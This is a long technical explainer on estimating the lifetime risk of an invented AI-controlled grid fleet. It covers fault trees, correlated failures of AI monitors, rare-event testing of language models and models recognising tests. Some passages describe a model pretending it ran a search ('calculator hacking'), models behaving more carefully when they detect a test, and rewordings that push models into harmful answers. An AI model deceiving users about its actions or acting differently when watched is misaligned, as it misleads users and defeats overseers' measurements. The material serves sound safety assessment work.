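Each number needs its own evidence. The fleet would log about 30 dangerous commands in its first three years, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.13 and 0.29 per site-year. Manufacturers have failure data for sensors and valves, and by the 3/T rule about 3,000 consecutive successful tests would support the figure for the limiter as a whole. The operator's figure would need the same number of realistic drills.

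One failure in 1,000 demands is a reasonable claim for a safeguard that contains software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe the software-based protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which was required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. An analysis of the plant's risk model later found that one in 1,000 would still give a tolerable risk, and the regulator accepted the weaker figure.

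### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if a failure of the limiter tells us nothing about whether the operator will fail. Suppose the control-room display uses the limiter's sensor, and one in eight of the sensor's false readings looks completely normal. The operator then sees nothing wrong in 0.00005 of all cases, which is 5% of the limiter's failures. This is a common-cause failure. Engineers often model it with a beta factor, β, the share of each safeguard's failures that come from the shared cause:

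chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this gives 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about one in 20,000 instead of one in a million. With 300 dangerous commands expected over the fleet's life, the lifetime risk rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared sensor. Meeting the 1% target would require a β below about 3.3%.

The operating record can't show which version of the tree is right. The limiter fails equally often in both, and only 0.3 such failures are expected across the fleet in thirty years. To show at 95% confidence that β is below 3.3%, the operators would need about 92 limiter failures, with someone stepping in successfully each time. At ten dangerous commands a year across the fleet, that would take around 9,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*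 similarly concludes that, at extremely low failure rates, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions of redundant software fail independently.

Engineers therefore look for shared causes in the design, such as a common sensor, power supply or maintenance crew. For hardware, guidance in IEC 61508 includes a checklist that scores how well designers have separated the parts and converts the score to a β between 0.5% and 10%.

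### Programs with different authors

One way to avoid shared faults is to have separate teams build the safeguards. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes, and the system follows the majority output.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat and, if so, to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case much more often than independence would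 predict, and on some cases eight failed. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI coding agents as the programmers. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, producing 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs had the same geometric mistake, computing the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest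 circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the highest number from 10,469 to 419. It removed most of the errors that only one program made, but it couldn't remove an error that most of the group shared.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why even truly separate versions fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult and the next version is more likely to fail on it too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits the idea to Eckhardt and Lee. If the difficulty of an input is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it, then:

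chance that two versions both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

Suppose 99% of the example fleet's dangerous commands never defeat either safeguard. The other 1% come during severe storms, and each safeguard independently fails on one in ten of them. Each safeguard still fails on one command in 1,000 overall, but both fail on one in 10,000. The lifetime risk is then 3%, twice the risk with the shared sensor, even though the safeguards share no parts.

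Testing can make this worse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make versions more reliable but also more alike. If engineers test the limiter and drill the operators on the same list of emergencies, both will be weakest in emergencies the list leaves out.

### AI models as safeguards

An operator might use a second AI to check the first one's commands. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept the same false claim. It uses their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors, ρ:

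chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two safeguards each fail one time in 1,000 and their failures have a correlation of 0.05, both fail together about one time in 20,000. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations several times higher among 15 open models, using judgements read from the models' internal activity. The average was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If the fleet relied on two AI monitors with a correlation of 0.26, both would miss about one dangerous command in 3,800, and the lifetime risk would be 7.5%. This is an extrapolation, because the models in the study were wrong far more often than one time in 1,000, and rare failures may be more or less correlated than common ones.

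Pairing models from different families helped less than the fall in correlation suggests. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, while two from different families did so 8.9% of the time. With a second way of reading the models' activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The accuracy of each model mattered more than its family.

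Two copies of the same model are a particularly poor check on each other. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Some of this overlap probably arose because the second agent worked from the first one's output. Switching the second agent to a different model reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different company made no further difference. Pan and colleagues cite this work in advising engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of AI components without evidence that they fail independently.

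Larger groups have the same weakness. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independence would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

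Even careful measurements of how often pairs of models fail together can understate the chance that every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 5.2% of the maths problems, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, and the answer key could have been wrong on a few of them. More accurate models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more alike. Such models make fewer errors overall, but a second model catches a smaller share of them.

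Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied the whole method to a real AI system in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. Three models read web pages about chemicals and listed the official hazard warnings, and the system kept each warning that most of them reported. They estimated each model's failure probability and combined the three through a failure tree with a shared-cause fraction like β. The vote's estimated failure probability was between 3.6% and 6.2%, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model alone, because the two weaker models could outvote the best one.

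They assumed the shared-cause fraction rather than measuring it, but this made little difference here because the weaker models failed so often that their failures would regularly coincide by chance. The test also covered only nine chemicals. A more general finding is that the vote-counting software is a single point of failure. If it failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over even the middle model. The example fleet would have a similar weak point in whatever decides between the controller and an AI that checks it.

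### One model at fifty sites

The event tree treats a blocked command as a safe outcome, which is reasonable for one site because the limiter shuts the site down and its neighbours cover the lost output. But if all 50 sites supply the same grid, a fault in the controller could send the same dangerous command to all of them at once. Every limiter would work, every site would shut down, and the grid would collapse. The single-site tree has no path to this catastrophe, because no safeguard has failed.

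Each site has a shutdown of this kind on about one day in 1,800, so if the causes were separate, the chance of even ten on the same day would be negligible. But when sites share a model, a single trigger, such as a date the model mishandles or a type of storm that covers the whole region, could shut down many of them at once.

The fleet therefore needs a second tree, with a fleet-wide fault as its initiating event. The fleet's ten dangerous commands a year normally come from ten separate incidents. If one incident in 1,000 affected every site, a fleet-wide incident would occur about once a century, with a 26% chance of at least one in thirty years. To keep that chance below 1%, such incidents would have to occur less than once in about 3,000 years. The fleet's three clean years rule out only a rate above one a year.

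Installing updates at a few sites first would catch some of these faults, but not one triggered by a particular date. Using a different model at half the sites would also help, though the measurements above suggest that the two models would still share many errors. A stronger defence is to make sure the grid can keep running without the controller, for example by having each site fall back to a simple fixed setting instead of shutting down.

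### The operator as a component

The tree gives the operator a failure probability, as it does a valve. Analysts of nuclear plants have published such figures for operators for decades. SPAR-H, a method the NRC published in 2005, starts with a 1 in 100 chance that an operator misdiagnoses a problem and a 1 in 1,000 chance that an operator who understands it takes the wrong action. The analyst then adjusts for the conditions, multiplying the probability by five for extreme stress and by ten if there is barely enough time. If there is too little time, the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1.

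The example fleet's operator has to work out what is happening before acting, so one failure in 1,000 is optimistic. Available time may matter more than skill. In the earlier timing example, 22% of cases were still unresolved after six minutes and 5% after twelve.

Over-reliance on automation can raise the figure further. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people did a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 3% for those without it. The participants were students rather than trained operators, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a control room.

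The choice of figure changes the fleet's lifetime risk by a factor of several hundred, even if the operator and the limiter fail independently:

| Basis for the operator's failure probability | Probability | Lifetime risk (example fleet, invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action after a correct diagnosis | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Misdiagnosis in normal conditions | 1% | 0.3% |
| Twelve minutes to respond | 5% | 1.5% |
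| Misdiagnosis with barely enough time | 10% | 3% |
| Six minutes to respond | 22% | 6.5% |
| Over-reliance, as in the 1999 experiment | 41% | 12% |

The NRC's figure of 0.8 for the operators at Davis-Besse was worse than any of these.

One human error also makes the next more likely when the same crew has to make two checks or a supervisor reviews a colleague's decision. SPAR-H allows for this with several levels of dependence. At the lowest level above zero, the chance that the second person fails after the first is (1 + 19p)/20, where p is the second person's usual failure probability. This chance is at least 1 in 20, however small p is. Adding a second operator would therefore cut the risk by at most a factor of 20, and by less if both relied on the same display.

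### Adapting the method to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues explain why ordinary fault trees don't work well inside an AI model. Engineers can divide a power network into generators, transformers and breakers, each with a known failure rate, but a neural network has no such parts. An AI can also fail in ways that nobody has included in the tree. The example tree avoids the first problem by treating the whole controller as a single source of dangerous commands, and the rate of those commands comes from the log.

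For new systems with no such log, Wisakanto and colleagues propose a broader framework. Assessors look for hazards in an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and the actions it can take, then trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society. They record their assumptions and evidence, and a workbook combines their estimates into a report card. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the evidence rarely supports anything more precise.

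Such bands are useful for finding the worst hazards, but they may be too wide to show whether a system meets its target. A band from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ catastrophes per site-year would put the example fleet's lifetime risk between 0.15% and 1.5%, so the fleet could be below or above the 1% limit.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, December 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, sets out how risk models could fit into regulation. The paper gives no estimate of its own, but recommends that each scenario run from hazard to harm, with a probability for each step. It notes that most public estimates measure only what a model can do, which is an input to a risk model and not a risk. It also criticises published work for neglecting the dependence between events, an omission that changed the example fleet's result by a factor of 50. Under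 one arrangement the paper suggests, developers would build the models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, describes a way to estimate risk before an AI has a track record. The analyst starts with a distribution based on data from a similar system, such as an older kind of warehouse robot, and adds a small chance of an extreme failure to represent the AI. The analyst then updates the distribution as data from the AI itself comes in.

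Perrier simulated an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them. In one simulation, using AI at every stage cut the chance of a bad outcome from 17% to 5%, but the average of the worst 5% of outcomes rose from 50 to 63 units of cost or delay. In a second simulation, which linked the stages differently, AI raised the chance of a bad outcome from 4% to 11%. The two simulations defined a bad outcome differently. Perrier assumed the inputs to both, including a 2% chance of extreme failure at an AI stage, so the results demonstrate the technique but are not evidence about real AI systems. They also show how much the choice of link between stages can affect the results.

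### What the tree leaves out

A tree contains only the failures that somebody thought of. The example tree has no branch for a series of normal-looking commands that together wreck the plant. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers often derive such models from the design, so the models repeat the designers' omissions. If nobody specified what the limiter should do in a certain situation, the tree probably won't have a branch for it either. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing a modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Reactor accidents have also been more frequent than plant models predicted.

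Defenders of the method reply that a tree is useful even when its total is wrong, because it shows which weaknesses matter most. The example fleet's operators could use theirs to compare three improvements:

| Change (example fleet, invented) | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|
| None, with 5% of failures shared | 1.5% |
| Operators ten times less likely to fail on their own | 1.5% |
| Half as many dangerous commands | 0.8% |
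| Better separation of sensors, halving the shared failures | 0.8% |

Years of extra training would barely reduce the risk, while better separation of the sensors would bring the fleet under its target. This ranking would hold even if dangerous commands were ten times as common. A tree also makes its assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. If a sceptic asks why the shared fraction is 5% and not 20%, the operators can answer with wiring diagrams or a test that feeds the limiter and the display a false reading.

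This defends the ranking well but the total poorly. Every missing route adds to the risk, so if the other numbers are right, the total is a minimum. The fleet's near misses suggest how much might be missing. Their scores, which covered every kind of incident the operators had noticed, came to 2 × 10⁻⁵ catastrophes per site-year, while the tree gives 1 × 10⁻⁵ with the shared sensor and only 2 × 10⁻⁷ if the safeguards are independent. An assessor could add a branch of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for all other causes, which would raise the lifetime risk to about 3%, but this would still leave out any failure that gives no warning.

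## Testing for behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary tests

The invented example fleet's event tree is missing a branch in which a series of normal-looking commands together wreck the plant. The fleet has never recorded such a series, so engineers can't estimate its rate from the log. They can look for such failures in a simulator, but if they simply count them, they need about 100 to measure the probability to within 10%. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million runs, or 19 years on one computer at ten minutes a run.

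Importance sampling, subset simulation and extreme value extrapolation can all estimate a probability that small from a few thousand runs or fewer. To compare them, suppose each site in the example fleet goes through one severe storm a year. During a storm the controller keeps rerouting power. The limiter would allow each command, but together the commands can heat the site's main transformer to 140°C, which destroys it. The engineers want to know how often this would happen in a storm if no operator stepped in.

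### Making dangerous conditions more common

In importance sampling, testers make dangerous conditions more common than they are in the field and then correct for having done so. If a set of conditions x has probability p(x) in the field and q(x) in the test, each run gets the weight p(x)/q(x):

probability of failure ≈ (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)] × fᵢ

Here n is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run i ended in failure and 0 if it didn't.

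Suppose one severe storm in 1,000 strikes while a cooling fan is broken. The engineers break the fan in half of their 1,000 simulated storms, and the transformer reaches 140°C in 50 of those 500. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or 1 failure in 10,000 severe storms. An ordinary test would need about 550,000 runs to be as precise.

This method can go wrong when a failure is rare but has a large weight. A storm with a working fan has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among those 500 runs would make the estimate 21 times higher. If such storms destroy the transformer one time in 10,000, the true probability is twice the estimate, but the 500 runs have a 95% chance of showing no failure. Most tests would therefore give an estimate that is too low, even though the method is right on average over many repeated tests.

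*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes an accelerated test of this kind for driverless cars. The simulator uses a model of normal human driving, but raises the probability that one of the vehicles around the test car will make a dangerous manoeuvre while the others drive as usual. Weighting the runs to correct for this gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in normal traffic. If drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters and the simulator raises that to once in ten, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

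Without the weights, this would be an ordinary stress test. Pan and colleagues list several ways to accelerate AI tests, including heavier use, corrupted inputs and harsher surroundings. Such tests can reveal failures quickly, but testers can't use them to estimate the probability of failure unless they know how much more common these conditions are in the tests than in normal use.

A language model's answers also vary by chance, because the model usually picks each word partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it picked words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. To estimate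 such probabilities from fewer samples, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. They needed only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. An outside assessor may not be able to use this method, because it requires access to the model's internals.

### Reaching the failure in stages

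Subset simulation breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. To reach 140°C, the transformer has to pass 110, 120 and 130°C on the way, so:

P(140) = P(110) × P(120 given 110) × P(130 given 120) × P(140 given 130)

The engineers start with 1,000 random storms, and 100 of them take the transformer to 110°C. They keep those 100 and use them to generate 900 more that also reach 110°C. Of these 1,000 storms, 100 reach 120°C. They do the same from 120°C and from 130°C, and each time a tenth of the storms reach the next level. The probability of reaching 140°C is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, and the test has taken 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 runs. An ordinary test of that size would have a 69% chance of showing no failure.

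Engineers can generate the extra storms by splitting, which *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) applies to networks. The simulator saves its complete state when a run reaches a level, and engineers restart copies from that point with different random events. Alternatively, they can slightly change the starting conditions of a storm that reached the level and keep the new version only if it gets there too. The rule for accepting changes must also favour conditions that are common in the field, or the result would no longer be the probability in the field.

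Errors in the fractions compound when the fractions are multiplied. With 1,000 runs per level, each fraction has a random error of about 9.5%. Over four levels this would come to about 19% if the runs were independent, but it is larger in practice because the new storms resemble the ones they came from. Systematic errors are more serious. If the simulator makes every step half as likely as it really is, the measured fractions are 10% when the true ones are 20%, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. A probability of one in a million would need six levels, and the same error would then make the estimate too low by a factor of 64.

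*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) ran almost exactly this test on language models, using only the models' answers. It counted as a failure any answer of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments), which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. A tenth of the prompts tested at each of the first three levels produced answers that long, as did 33.5% at the last. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimated failure rate of 3.4 in 10,000, from 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was about 1 in 76. In four easier cases that ordinary sampling could also measure, the two methods agreed.

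Temperature and length are convenient because they show how close a run came to failing, but many failures have no such score. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) constructs one from labelled examples by measuring how close a safety classifier's internal state is to its states in known failures. The paper uses this score to estimate how often users would get a model to break its safety rules, given the share of users who try. When that share was at least 1 in 1,000, the estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the real accuracy could be worse.

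### Extrapolating from the worst results

Extreme value extrapolation needs only an ordinary test. The tester looks at the highest scores and extends their pattern to scores that nobody has observed. For many quantities, the chance of exceeding a high score s falls roughly exponentially:

ln P(score > s) ≈ b − a × s

Suppose the engineers simulate 1,000 random storms. Ten heat the transformer above 120°C, and one heats it above 130°C. Each extra 10 degrees makes such temperatures ten times rarer, so about one storm in 10,000 should heat it above 140°C.

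Ten results determine the slope only to within about a third. If each factor of ten really takes 6.8 degrees, the answer is about 1 in 90,000, and if it takes 13.2 degrees, it is 1 in 3,300. For some quantities, such as the costs of nuclear accidents, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than an exponential, so a straight line would make those values look much too rare.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this approach to forecast how a model would behave when it received far more queries than its developers could test. They measured the probability p that each test query would produce a harmful output and converted it to the score −ln(−ln p), because the tail of these scores plots as a nearly straight line. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of n queries, they used the line to find the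 score that one query in n should exceed.

Their main test covered instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some errors were far larger, and the average was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. This is a strong reason to fit the tail separately in a safety estimate, because the bell curve's fit depends mostly on typical queries, which contain little information about the worst ones.

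To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which misses other ways of saying the same thing. Angell and colleagues' method could replace that proxy with an estimate covering every harmful answer. But the longest forecasts went only about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. A system that handles billions of queries would need a longer extrapolation, and nobody has checked one that long against real outcomes.

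### Comparing estimates with known answers

To measure the accuracy of these methods, researchers need events that are rare but still frequent enough to count by brute force. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran very small models on 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens that a model would produce between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then tested how accurately each method could estimate those probabilities from only 65,536 runs.

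Importance sampling did best overall. The other approach extrapolated from the model's internal activity. It split the activity on each input into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The approach doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reanalysed the same data and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because none of the inputs it sampled produced them. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method, a form of splitting applied to the internal activity, had less bias but was less consistent from one token to another. Which method performed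 best depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. An assessor of a reactor controller would probably accept some overestimation, but should never use a zero from such a test as a failure probability.

More recent work has estimated the probability of similarly rare events in larger models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that retrains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, then weights the copy's outputs to correct for the retraining. It was tested on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For the best-verified events, with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for retraining. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller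 model, 95% of estimates for such events were typically accurate to within a factor of about 16. That is enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that a system narrowly meets its target.

### When a good estimate is wrong for the field

All of these comparisons drew the test cases and the true answers from the same source. But a lifetime estimate has to apply in the field, where the rare failure may have a different mechanism from the ones in the test. Suppose the example fleet's controller also has a software fault that destroys the transformer in one storm in 5,000, with no unusual heating beforehand. The true probability is then three times the estimate of 1 in 10,000. Extending the line of temperatures would never reveal the fault, and 1,000 random storms would have an 82% chance of not triggering it.

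Subset simulation could miss it too, because the engineers keep the storms that heat the transformer most and discard the rest. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that when a system can fail in several ways, the samples can become trapped around one of them. To prevent this, they keep samples in several directions at every level. Repeating the test from different starting storms, or with a different score, may also expose a route to failure the first test missed.

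More runs don't help if the simulator leaves out the cause of the failure. Pan and colleagues, who studied how errors spread through a driverless car, note that doubts about realism still limit what simulated data can show. OpenAI measured the size of this problem for its chatbot in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour.

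For most kinds of misbehaviour, the predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but behaves as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was a mismatch between the test set-up and the real service. With a perfect match, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold. A controller that acts on a power grid is much harder to reproduce in tests than a chat, so predictions of its failure rate could easily be wrong by more than a factor of 21.

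Real inputs can also differ from the sampled ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts from the vocabulary of a second model, and changing that model changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. They say their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions and do not show how common the behaviour is in use. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, if nearly all violations come from attackers, a tenfold rise in the share of attackers raises the violation rate about tenfold, even though the model is the same.

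### Models that recognise a test

A modern AI model can often tell a test from real use. If it behaves more carefully in tests, they will underestimate its failure rate. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. In every group of standard tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The format alone, such as exam-style questions, often showed that a transcript was a test. In tests of the model's alignment, its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1% to 27% of cases, compared with about 1 in 5,600 in real use.

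Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, but it could make estimates of rare failures much too low. Suppose the example fleet's controller recognises 99% of simulated storms and never fails in those. A simple count of failures would then be 100 times too low, and more sampling would not correct it.

OpenAI largely solved this problem by replaying real conversations, with every measure of test awareness within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use. Operators of a grid controller could similarly replay recorded sensor data. But ordinary records contain few extreme conditions, which is why engineers use rare-event methods. A simulated storm probably becomes easier to recognise as artificial as it gets further from anything on record. Comparing the controller's behaviour in a replayed storm and in a simulated copy would give some idea of how much the simulation itself changes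 that behaviour.

### Using the result in a lifetime estimate

A rare-event test gives the probability of failure per input, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) assesses image classifiers by the probability of misclassification per random input, where "random" means drawn according to the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. As with a probability of failure on demand, the assessor multiplies this probability by how often such inputs occur in the field to get a failure rate, and then by the chance that the remaining safeguards fail.

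For the example fleet, that is one severe storm per site-year × 1 in 10,000 × the 5% chance that an operator with twelve minutes to respond doesn't act in time, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ catastrophes per site-year. Adding this branch to the event tree with the shared sensor raises the lifetime risk from 1.5% to about 2.2%. The branch covers only severe storms and only the version of the controller that the engineers tested. Heatwaves and cyberattacks would each need their own input distribution and frequency.

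Field records are far too short to check the final probability, but they are long enough to check the early levels. In three years the fleet has been through 150 severe storms. If the simulator is accurate, about 15 of them should have heated the transformer past 110°C, and one or two past 120°C. Suppose 30 did so past 110°C, far more than chance would explain if the storms were independent. The simulator would then be underestimating the probability of reaching the first level by a factor of two. If it made the same error at all four levels, the true probability would be 16 times the estimate, and storms alone would give the fleet a lifetime risk of about 11%.

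## Adding up the risk over decades

The invented example fleet now has several possible failure rates. Its near misses suggest 2 × 10⁻⁵ catastrophes per site-year. The event tree, with the shared sensor and the storm branch, gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about 9 × 10⁻⁵ if the simulator makes the same twofold error at every level. The clean record is compatible with much higher rates. To get a single lifetime risk, an assessor has to decide how plausible each rate is, allow for changes in the rate, and add up the risk over the fleet's remaining 1,350 site-years.

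### Rates that rise or fall

When the rate changes gradually, the sum over periods becomes an integral:

lifetime risk = 1 − exp(−Λ), where Λ = ∫ r(t) × n(t) dt

Here r(t) is the failure rate per site-year at time t, and n(t) is the number of sites running then. The lifetime risk depends only on the total, Λ, and a dangerous year adds the same amount to Λ whenever it comes.

Assessors who agree on the present rate can still disagree widely about the lifetime risk. Every row below starts at 2 × 10⁻⁵ catastrophes per site-year and covers 50 sites for 27 years.

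| Path of the rate (example fleet, invented) | Λ | Risk over 27 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% a year | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| Half of it falls 10% a year, the other half never falls | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| Constant | 0.027 | 2.7% |
| Constant, except for one later year at ten times the rate | 0.036 | 3.5% |
| Rises 10% a year | 0.121 | 11.4% |

The rising rate leads to 12 times the risk of the falling one, but we could not tell from the next three years which is right, because we would expect 0.0033 catastrophes in that time if the rate is rising and 0.0027 if it is falling. The assessor has to look instead at what could change the rate, such as worn sensors, operators losing practice or new permissions for the controller.

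The path of the failure rate also determines how much retiring the system early would help. If the rate rises, two thirds of the risk comes in the last ten years, and retiring the system before then would cut the total from 11.4% to 4.0%. If the rate falls, doing so would cut the total by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Hellman uses a constant rate for nuclear war while accepting that the real rate varies enormously. The worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years but only 0.13% of the time, which would make it nearly 80 times as dangerous as the average month. Nobody knows when the next such month will come, so Hellman spreads the risk evenly over the future. This works because the formula uses only the total risk, but the average has to include the dangerous periods. If the example fleet's first three years happened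 to be calm, their average would be too low for the next 27.

### Several possible rates

Suppose an assessor has considered all the evidence, including the three clean years, and settles on three possible rates for the example fleet. There is a 50% chance that the safeguards are better than the estimates assume, a 40% chance that the near-miss scores are about right, and a 10% chance that every estimate has missed something important. The lifetime risk is then a weighted average of the risks at each rate:

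lifetime risk = Σ weight × (1 − exp(−rate × exposure))

| Rate per site-year (example fleet, invented) | Weight | Risk at this rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% | 0.27% | 0.13% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40% | 2.7% | 1.07% |
| 10⁻³ | 10% | 74% | 7.4% |
| All three | 100% | | 8.6% |

The worst case has only a tenth of the weight but accounts for about 86% of the risk. Its weight is largely a judgement, because the operating record provides little evidence about it. Even at the worst-case rate of 10⁻³, the fleet would have had an 86% chance of three years without a catastrophic failure, so those years lowered the weight only from about 11.4% to 10%.

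The same thing happens when the possible rates form a smooth curve. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) use a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For a wide curve whose most likely value is 0.003 failures per demand, the mean is 0.01, because the high rates raise the average far more than the low ones lower it. With a still wider curve, the mean can be a hundred times the most likely value. They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety-critical system. The group was about 90% confident that the system would fail on fewer than one demand in 100, yet the mean of their judgements was one in 100. In the example fleet, the mean rate is 1.09 × 10⁻⁴, about 55 times the most likely rate.

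Strigini (2025) gives a starker example in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have one on every hundredth flight. Someone who boards a new model, knowing nothing else about it, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident on that flight. Making the good models ten times safer would barely change that risk.

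### The chance of a failure and the expected number

The example fleet's lifetime risk is 8.6%. Calculating it from the mean rate alone would overstate it, giving 1 − exp(−1.09 × 10⁻⁴ × 1,350), or 13.7%.

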